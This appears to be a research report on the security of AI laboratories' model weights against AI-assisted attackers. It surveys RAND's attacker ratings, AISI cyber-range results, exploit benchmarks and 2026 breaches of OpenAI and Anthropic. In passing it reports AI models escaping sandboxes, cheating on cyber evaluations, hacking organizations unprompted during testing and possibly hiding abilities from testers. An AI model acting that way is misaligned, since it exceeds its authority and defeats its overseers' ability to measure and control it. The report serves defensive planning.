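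Individual software flaws can also stay secret for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study which found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and someone else publicly disclosing it. If that average still held, many flaws found in 2026 would not become public until the 2030s.

Reusing tools also makes each attack cheaper. RAND gives the example of a way into a popular web browser, which is estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that used it in 50 operations would spend $10,000 on each, which is within an OC2 budget. Each use carries some risk that defenders will discover the flaw, which limits the savings. An AI agent that can hack is also a reusable tool, and copying it costs almost nothing, so groups far smaller than a state may come to benefit from reuse in the same way.

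RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker would be a foreign state working in secret. A laboratory would be much harder to defend against its own government, if that government were willing to use its powers against it.

Some of RAND's other choices raise the scores. RAND assumed a target with weak defenses, counted partial progress as success, and scored the most capable attacker in each category. The reasons for underestimation apply mainly to states, so the ratings probably overstate the danger that amateurs and criminals posed to a well-defended laboratory in 2024, and may understate the danger from intelligence services.

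### How far to trust the ratings

The two studies are not independent. Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both, and the second started from the first one's list. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, co-wrote the 2024 report, according to the company's web page *Securing AI Model Weights*. Employees of RAND and Irregular, and the lead researcher of RAND's second study, also contributed to the main attempt to measure how much AI helps attackers. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* (April 2025) extends RAND's security levels and draws partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops. Many participants in these projects are unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how many took part in more than one. Agreement between the projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

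The scores from RAND's two studies may not measure the same thing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their ratings in one chapter as a scale from 1 to 5 and in another as yes-or-no answers converted to a five-point scale. Yes-or-no answers would show how many experts think an attack is feasible, not how often it would work. If all 20 experts thought an attack had a 30% chance of working and called that feasible, it could receive the top score, whereas RAND's 2024 scale would give it a 2. Their study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing sensitive information into compartments.

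The procedure may also have influenced the answers, because RAND showed its experts tentative scores before asking for changes, and people tend to stay close to a score they have seen. The approach is practical, though, since few experts would rate 38 attacks at five levels from scratch.

Each set of ratings describes attackers at a single date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published theirs in July 2026, 14 months after the workshop, and AI systems had become much better at hacking by then. Neither study tied its scores to a stated level of AI ability, so when a better model appears, an owner can update the scores only by asking the experts again.

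The ratings also fit poorly for a lone attacker whose AI agents hack as well as ten professionals, because RAND uses a single scale on which skill, money and staff rise together. The score for bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, but the agents do not give the attacker ten people who can befriend employees. An owner can partly correct for this by using a different column of RAND's table for each kind of attack, perhaps OC3 or OC4 for software flaws and OC1 for bribery and physical entry. RAND advises readers to adapt the assessments where the attackers they expect differ from its categories.

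### Estimates of how much AI helps attackers

Some experts have been asked about AI directly. In discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants worried that many frontier laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or a startup. The Federation judged that AI systems able to act alone for even short periods might speed up attacks and make sophisticated ones cheaper, but it did not say by how much.

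*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It calculates the expected yearly damage in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular hacking problems.

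Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they covered only one of the nine scenarios, in which an OC3 group uses ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against a smaller company. Each expert made about 50 estimates for that scenario alone, discussed them with the others, and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

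In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, but AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Expected damage fell for OC5 espionage, the scenario closest to the theft of weights. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would get in the way of skilled state hackers, but Murray and colleagues also traced the fall to the overly narrow ranges these experts gave, so it is poor evidence that AI holds states back.

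In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities and differed mainly on quantities, such as the number of attackers. Such differences grow when the four factors are multiplied to estimate damage. An expert who thinks AI raises each factor by 20% expects about twice the damage, while one who thinks it doubles each factor expects 16 times as much.

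With only nine experts, one careless answer can also affect the results. One expert apparently ignored the starting value without AI and gave a figure a third of its size. Another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult the problems the AI system could solve were. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

Their method still improves on RAND's in two ways. First, it follows a protocol that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes as a way to reduce overconfidence. For each question, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Second, each estimate depends on a stated AI ability, so an owner can look up a different estimate when models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models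 and the efficacy of safeguards* took a similar approach with a larger group of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters, who estimated how the risk of a human-caused epidemic would change if models gained certain abilities. Nobody has published a comparable study on the theft of model weights.

The institute also surveyed a panel of AI experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert made these predictions for the cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI, in billions of dollars:

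| AI progress by 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| Rapid | 31 | 50 | 70 |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Surprisingly, the experts expected this to raise losses in 2031 by only about half. Reported losses grew by roughly 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. The rapid forecast implies growth of about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031, a slowdown even with extremely capable AI. The experts may have expected better defenses or been reluctant to project a steep trend. They were also less certain than the medians suggest, and gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in 2031 if progress is rapid.

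These numbers are only loosely related to laboratory security. Many respondents expected deception, such as faked voices and personalized messages, to cause most of the growth. A large increase in fraud would not show that criminals could break into an isolated network, and a single theft of model weights might not appear in the FBI's figures.

### Forecasts that have come due

Few forecasts about AI-equipped attackers can be checked yet. The FBI's loss figures for 2026 are not yet known, and AI 2027's projections run to December 2027.

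In 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether, before 2025, people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for more than $1 billion of infrastructure damage in any G20 country. The 84 forecasters put the chance at about 1%, and no such disaster happened. This is weak evidence that they understood the risk, because someone who had said 10% would have expected the same result. The question also concerned visible damage, whereas a thief who copied a laboratory's model weights would try to leave no sign.

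Forecasters did worse at predicting AI's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had underestimated scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They overestimated progress on a software engineering test, where their median forecast was 88% and the best result was 81%.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations forecasters gave and suggested two likely causes for the Cybench error. Many forecasters had called the test hard without projecting the existing trend in scores. Many had also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Since this second mistake was about what companies would disclose, part of the error may not reflect how well forecasters judge AI's abilities. Future surveys could use separate questions for what models will be able to do and what their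 developers will report.

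## Measured hacking ability of AI systems

Forecasters have underestimated how well AI systems would hack, but testers with access to a model can measure its ability directly. They use simulated company networks that a model must cross in many steps, sets of separate security tasks, and time horizons, which express ability as the length of task a model can complete. AI systems are improving quickly by all of these measures, and many of the tests are now too easy for the newest models.

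### Simulated company networks

On December 1, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges planted a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy has no planted route. Its designers wrote a threat model and put the network through a security review, so an AI model had to find an unintended way in.

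The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI laboratory more closely than most test networks do. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber security agency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

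AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Zero Energy's designers were in much the same position as a laboratory's security team. They knew that AI was improving and followed good practice, but still underestimated how capable the next attacker would be.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop public users from hacking with it. The result therefore does not show that an OpenAI customer could break into a real company. But the missing safeguards matter less to a laboratory worried about attackers with a stolen model or about its own AI systems, since either may lack safeguards too.

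AISI's two earlier ranges show how ability grew before Zero Energy. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert between 14 and 20 hours, depending on the estimate. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unsigned summary of AISI's work, puts the cost at about £65 per attempt. It says the best model 18 months before Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged fewer than two steps. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 steps, or about 16 with a larger computing budget.

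Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then received a later version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", the industrial control range that no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. A laboratory that updates its threat model only when a company announces a new product would have missed this improvement.

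Counting steps also gives more warning than counting successes. A model that gets halfway through a network and one that gets nowhere both score zero for completed attacks, but the first is much closer to succeeding. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, and an owner who had seen only the first result might have thought the network was secure.

Other simulated attacks were still hard for the best models in June. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compiles scores from a set of full attack scenarios designed by the AI security company Irregular. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

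### Separate security tasks

The oldest tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. AISI sorts its challenges into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete any of the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

Models now score close to the maximum on many of these challenges, so testers have turned to flaws in real software. An attacker must both discover a flaw and develop an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it, and the newer tests measure both skills.

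Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares three of the company's recent models. In one test, a model receives known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser and must produce a working exploit. In another, based on 228 open-source projects, it must find a flaw by itself and exploit it as fully as possible.

| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
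| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| Open-source projects: found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Open-source projects: took full control | 4 times | 13 times | 17 times |

The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but the Mythos models were far better at exploiting them. Mythos 5.1 still took full control of only 17 of roughly 830 targets in the open-source test, or about 2%. It did much better on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. With standard protections switched on, it fully exploited the flaw in 222 of 410 attempts.

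Anthropic followed this with Mythos 5.2 in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the company found it better at discovering flaws and less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the company charged for Mythos 5 in June. An attacker can therefore buy more work each year with the same budget, even if the models stop improving.

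Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about developing exploits, into one index to measure growth in hacking ability. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

### Time horizons

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. This puts tasks of different difficulty on one scale. To estimate the time horizon, testers record how often the model succeeds at tasks of each length and fit a curve to the results. The nonprofit METR developed the method for software engineering, and others have applied it to hacking.

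According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research conducted a study with ten professional security experts. With a budget of two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of about three hours, meaning that they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long.

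AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter 80% success rate, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which would cost at most $100 at Mythos 5.2's list prices.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers usually report how long they take to double:

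| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AISI's February estimate does not depend much on any one model, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI nearly halved its estimate in three months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the new trend by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

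The tests also have too few hard tasks to measure the most capable systems. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI's tasks therefore cannot show whether its time horizon is a little over 12 hours or far longer.

The success rate a defender needs to know depends on the attacker, and neither of these two is quite right. An attacker who can easily retry may need only a 20% chance, while one who must avoid setting off a single alarm needs much better odds than 80%.

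### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a program to secure important software that included up to $100 million in credits for its models. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could find zero-days in both open-source and closed-source software and develop working exploits with little human guidance. Opus 4.6 had turned the Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

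Outside evidence strongly supports the claim about exploits. AISI ran its own tests, and Epoch AI's index includes benchmarks that Anthropic did not design. The evidence about discovering flaws is more mixed. Epoch AI counted publicly recorded flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organizations and found 142% more than its 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, and many flaws found in those months had probably not been recorded yet.

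This could reflect a better model or much more searching. Epoch AI pointed out that companies suddenly had a large budget for finding flaws, and that earlier models might have found many of the same ones. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

Reports from companies in the program also varied. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new classes of flaw. In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several other AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.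 Both save time for the people who check its findings.

Epoch AI's count includes recorded flaws whether or not they have been fixed, and a fix protects only those who install it. Repair is much slower than discovery. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks, a speedup of at least 17 times. Yet many companies take weeks or months to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026).

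That delay is becoming more dangerous. Anthropic tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of nearly 900 known flaws, with time limits of two and six hours to produce an exploit. Installing updates within a week may therefore be too slow for some flaws. A laboratory can install updates faster, but it also depends on how quickly its suppliers write them.

The Firefox flaws show how the same ability can help both attackers and defenders. Opus 4.6 found them, Mozilla fixed them in the next version, and Anthropic then used them to measure how well its models could attack. A company that sells such a model can try to restrict who uses it and for what. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a single model sold in two forms, one for the public with strong safeguards and one for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted.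 *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic extended access to companies' security teams and required human review.

The safeguards partly separate defensive from offensive use. Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, is allowed to search source code for flaws, which mostly helps defenders, but is not allowed to search compiled programs when the user lacks the source code. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to bypass the safeguards and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic says bypassing them is extremely difficult but not impossible.

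Restrictions on access also lose value as other developers catch up. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's restrictions. AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking, was four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the newer gap also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026, though its unusually large lead may have taken longer to close. Defenders with early access had at most a few months to find and fix their flaws first.

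### Why the scores can mislead

Token limits and simple tools make models look weaker in these tests than they are. AISI limits its time horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Its network tests allow up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that performance would keep improving beyond that. AISI has found that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve, as well as how capable each model looks, so a published doubling time depends partly on the token limit testers choose. The time horizon tests also give models only simple tools, and a determined attacker would build better ones.

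A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. If a model hid its abilities during a test, the laboratory would prepare for too weak an attacker. The danger would be greatest if the laboratory then used that model for its own internal work.

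Other features of these tests make success easier than it would be in practice. AISI's two earlier ranges were small networks with no active defenders looking for intruders, and the attacker started with a foothold inside. The Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's protections. Benchmarks of known flaws give the model the location of each flaw, and some of the flaws may have been described in its training data. AISI is adding active defenses to its ranges, which should show how much difference the defenses make.

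Cheating is harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that gets the answer by an unintended route has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure, so its score is too high. But real attackers can use unintended routes too, and some AI agents have broken into real organizations during tests.

Scores tend to understate what a model can do and overstate how well that ability would work against a defended target. An owner can therefore reasonably treat a high score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, but not as the probability that an attack on a well-run laboratory would succeed.

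### Placing results on RAND's scale

The operators of a laboratory built to SL3 need to know whether an AI system can do what an OC3 attacker can. Nobody appears to have placed a published test result on RAND's scale. Murray and colleagues came closest by asking experts how much an AI system with a given ability would help attackers at different levels, but the answers don't show what the system could do alone.

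Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that the policies of the Forum's members focus on whether AI lets unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can attack without human help. The policies generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. Anthropic uses its own two-tier scale. It put Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, which is for models that assist with known attack methods and still need people for large operations. The upper tier is for models that can run whole operations alone and develop new offensive methods. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to the upper tier but had not shown any new offensive capability.

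In a rough comparison with RAND's table, the matching attacker level depends on whether time, money or skill is compared. The Last Ones takes 14 to 20 expert hours, which is well within the reach of an OC2 attacker. The fastest attack on Zero Energy cost $50, which even an OC1 attacker could afford, and an OC2 budget of $10,000 would pay for 200 such runs. But breaking into a network that experts had designed and reviewed is far beyond the skill of the hobbyists in OC1.

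None of these tests covers bribery, physical entry, tampering with hardware or staying hidden for a year, which account for much of the difference between OC3 and the levels above it. Test scores can therefore help an owner choose a level for attacks on software, but they provide almost no information about these other methods. A more direct approach would be to give teams of people an OC2 or OC3 budget, have them attack the same network that the models attack, and compare the results.

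### Turning a safety margin into months

Lenstra and Verheul could forecast key lengths because they had a unit for measuring attacks, the testing of one key. The time horizon is the nearest equivalent for hacking. If a defense would stop any attacker whose time horizon is less than *M* times that of today's best model, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the defense will stop the best models for *D* × log₂(*M*) months.

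Suppose that breaking into a laboratory's research network would take an expert 96 hours and that the best model available to attackers can manage 12-hour tasks. The margin is a factor of eight, or three doublings, and would last about 14 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. A laboratory can also work backwards to find how large a margin it would need today for a facility that takes three years to build.

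| Doubling time | How long an eightfold margin lasts | Margin needed to last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 202 times |
| 5.7 months | 17 months | 80 times |
| 8 months | 24 months | 23 times |

At the fastest of these rates, a facility that opened in three years would need to withstand attacks that would take an expert about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work, just to match attackers on its opening day. At the slowest rate, it would need to withstand attacks of about 270 hours. AISI's estimate moved from the slowest rate to the fastest between November 2025 and February 2026, so a laboratory that relied on a single published figure could misjudge the protection it needs by a factor of nine.

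The 14-month margin also depends on which attacker the laboratory plans for. An attacker who can use only open-weight models is four to seven months behind, which extends the margin to 18 to 21 months. An AI system inside the laboratory may be ahead of anything on the market, which shortens the margin by however long the laboratory holds its models before release.

Progress is also uneven, and a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, which was seven months ahead of trend, would use up half of a 14-month margin at once. Many defenses, such as a physical limit on outgoing data, can't be measured by how many hours an expert would need to defeat them. Where an estimate exists, it may be too high, because a network that would take 96 hours to break into by one route may have another that takes two hours. The laboratory could look for shorter routes by running the newest models against its own network,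 and repeat this whenever a better model appears.

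## What red teams have shown about well-defended organizations

The simulated networks that testers use to measure AI systems have no employees to deceive, and most have had no defenders watching for intruders. A red team attacks a real organization with its staff, suppliers and alarms in place, so its exercises are better evidence of whether an attack would succeed. The results still depend heavily on who is on the team and what the organization lets it do.

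### How an exercise is set up

The organization and the red team first agree on a goal, such as reaching a marked file stored next to the real model weights, and on a scope, the list of systems the team may attack. The scope often excludes suppliers' systems, because the organization cannot authorize attacks on property it does not own. The rules usually forbid bribery, threats and damage, and may require the team to stop before it reads confidential material. A few managers know about the exercise and can halt it, but the security staff may not know, since one aim may be to see whether they notice.

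Exercises typically last weeks or months, whereas the strongest attackers on RAND's scale have a year or more. To save time, the organization may let the team start with an ordinary employee's laptop and account. The exercise then tests the inner defenses against an insider or intruder, but leaves the outer defenses untested.

Many companies also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Participants work at their own expense, choose their own targets within the published rules, and earn money only if they find something.

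If a red team gets in, an attacker with at least as much skill, time and access could probably do the same. A failed attempt means that attackers with less of all three would probably fail too, but it doesn't show whether stronger ones would. Mock attacks on nuclear plants have the same limitation. An attacker can also be stronger than the team in one respect and weaker in the others. For example, if experts fail to break into a network in three weeks, a mediocre hacker whose AI agents work on it for a year might still get in.

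A failed attack becomes less reassuring with each new AI model, as AISI found with its Zero Energy network. A laboratory should therefore record which models its red team used and treat the result as out of date once attackers have better models.

### One success against any number of failures

Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can never show a system to be secure. A single break-in proves that a system is insecure, but even after a thousand failed attempts, the next attacker may try something new.

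A red team's repeated failures can put an upper limit on its chance of success. A team with a 20% chance of success at each attempt would fail 14 times in a row less than 5% of the time. After 14 independent failures, a laboratory could therefore say with 95% confidence that such a team succeeds at most 20% of the time, which corresponds to the lowest score in RAND's 2024 ratings. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 failures. Real exercises are not independent, since the same people tend to try the same things, so a laboratory would need more failures than these figures. The limits apply only to attackers like the team, regardless of the number of failures.

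Herley argued that no evidence can refute the claim that a protection is necessary. A break-in refutes the claim that a set of protections is enough, but refuting a claim of necessity would require a system known to be secure without the protection, and no observation can establish that a system is secure. Herley concluded that requirements can only increase, because new or merely imagined attacks are reasons to add protections and no evidence can justify removing them.

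This may help explain why experts in RAND's second study could not settle whether laboratories need shielded rooms. A laboratory without shielded rooms that has never noticed a leak may be secure, lucky or unaware of a theft. The ratchet is also a problem for budgets, because an owner who waits for proof that a protection is unnecessary will pay for it forever. The owner can still drop a protection if the money would do more good elsewhere.

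Herley's argument is about what observation can show, so it does not rule out mathematical proofs of security against a stated list of actions. Those proofs improve when someone finds a gap, as happened with WPA2. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's account and mathematical theorems do in Imre Lakatos's, with each counterexample leading to a better claim. On this view, a red team's most useful finding is the assumption that failed, because the organization can then look for other places where it relied on it.

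Nobody has settled how much red-team testing is enough. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot reviewed a decade of calls to make security research more scientific and found little agreement about what that would mean.

### The Pentagon's red teams

DOT&E, a test office in the US Department of Defense, assesses how well military systems would work in combat, including under cyberattack. In fiscal 2018, it carried out more than 50 cyber assessments with the armed services and combatant commands. According to ExecutiveGov, the office concluded that the Pentagon's red teams were still less capable than advanced persistent threat groups, the best of which work for states.

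That finding complicates MeriTalk's report that, in the same year, the red teams sometimes had more difficulty getting in than before, although the tests still found weaknesses that could endanger missions. DOT&E judged that the improvements were not outpacing the growing abilities of foreign adversaries. If a foreign state improves faster than the testers do, a military network can become easier for the state to enter even as it becomes harder for the testers.

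OODA Loop adds that the office considered the military especially unprepared for automated attacks and the spread of AI. These results are about eight years old, and AI systems can now carry out whole attacks on simulated networks without human help. Red teams can use these systems too, so the gap between red teams and the strongest states may have narrowed or widened since.

More recent reports do not resolve this. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E wrote of all sorts of military systems that realistic operating conditions in its tests "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes". In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E said it did not have enough data to evaluate whether the systems US Cyber Command uses for its operations could keep working under cyberattack. For the third year running, it urged the command to prioritize and speed up work on finalizing the requirements for those systems.

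None of these findings is a success rate, so an owner cannot compare them with RAND's scores. They are better evidence that testing is difficult, since even a military with its own red teams and a dedicated test office had trouble imitating the strongest attackers and collecting enough data. The 2025 report also recommends that DOT&E's test ranges imitate both sides' future capabilities as well as their current ones. AI laboratories have at least as much reason to do this, because their attackers' tools change within months.

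### Exercises against critical infrastructure

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises for organizations that ask for them, and sometimes publishes what happened without naming the organization. In February 2023, it described an exercise from the previous year against a large critical infrastructure organization with several sites. Although CISA considered the organization's security mature, the team gained lasting access to the network, moved between sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones.

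An additional login check kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team had a workable plan for entering another but ran out of time, so its failure to get in is evidence only about attackers with similarly limited time. The organization never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

In November 2024, CISA reported on an exercise against another critical infrastructure organization. This time, the team took control of the organization's main network and several sensitive systems. It got in through an opening left by an earlier security tester. The organization had wrongly assumed that its own testing had not weakened its security. Staff found signs of the intrusion but did not act on them quickly. CISA also found that leaders had given low priority to a weakness their security team had identified, because they misjudged how likely an attacker was to exploit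 it and how much damage would follow.

Both organizations had security staff and tools, but in each case the main problem was that nobody noticed the intruders or responded in time. The two are not a representative sample, since they asked for help and agreed to publication. Human experts carried out these intrusions before AI agents were good at such work. An agent can now attempt a whole network attack cheaply, so many more attackers can afford to look for such weaknesses.

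### Hacktron and OpenAI

Outside researchers have also tested AI laboratories. In two cases from 2026, small teams used AI agents to get into a leading company's systems and then told the company. People chose the targets in both cases, whereas in other incidents AI systems broke into organizations unprompted. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* describes some of those incidents.

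The three researchers in the earlier case worked for Hacktron AI, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes as a small firm in India. On July 23, they began an operation against OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they took over employees' accounts and showed that they could reach the private repository holding the company's core source code. To demonstrate this without reading anything confidential, they submitted a harmless proposed change from an employee's account. They stopped there and reported what they had found, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

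Hacktron said it took less than 72 hours to get from its initial discovery to the repository, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. Kanchwala reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that the team spent under $3,000 on AI.

The failed assumption was that an intruder on OpenAI's public help forum could not use it to reach employees' work accounts. Another company makes the forum's software, and OpenAI's bug bounty did not cover testing it. Researchers who stayed within the bounty's scope would therefore have had no reason to look there, but a thief would not have cared about that limit.

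The researchers did not examine the source code, and nothing in these reports suggests that they reached model weights. They also did not show that they could alter OpenAI's systems, because companies normally review proposed changes before accepting them. But a thief with the same access could have read the code, which is an obvious place to look for algorithmic insights. Hacktron said the employees' accounts could also be connected to messaging and email.

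### Cathedral and Anthropic

Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the security startup Cathedral in 2026. That October, Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents went through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT, and reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

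Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that the systems contained some business contacts and basic user account records. Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access, told federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

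Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers'. If so, the 12-hour figure excludes much of the effort. The failed attempts are weak evidence that Anthropic's own software can withstand a team of this strength for a few days. They also fit Böhme and Moore's weakest-link model, since the team moved on to an easier route and Anthropic's defenses were only as good as those of the outside software it had connected to its systems.

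The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral followed the rules. In a draft report, Cathedral described a severe mismatch between new attack capabilities and the defenses around some of the country's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully complied with the bug bounty's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

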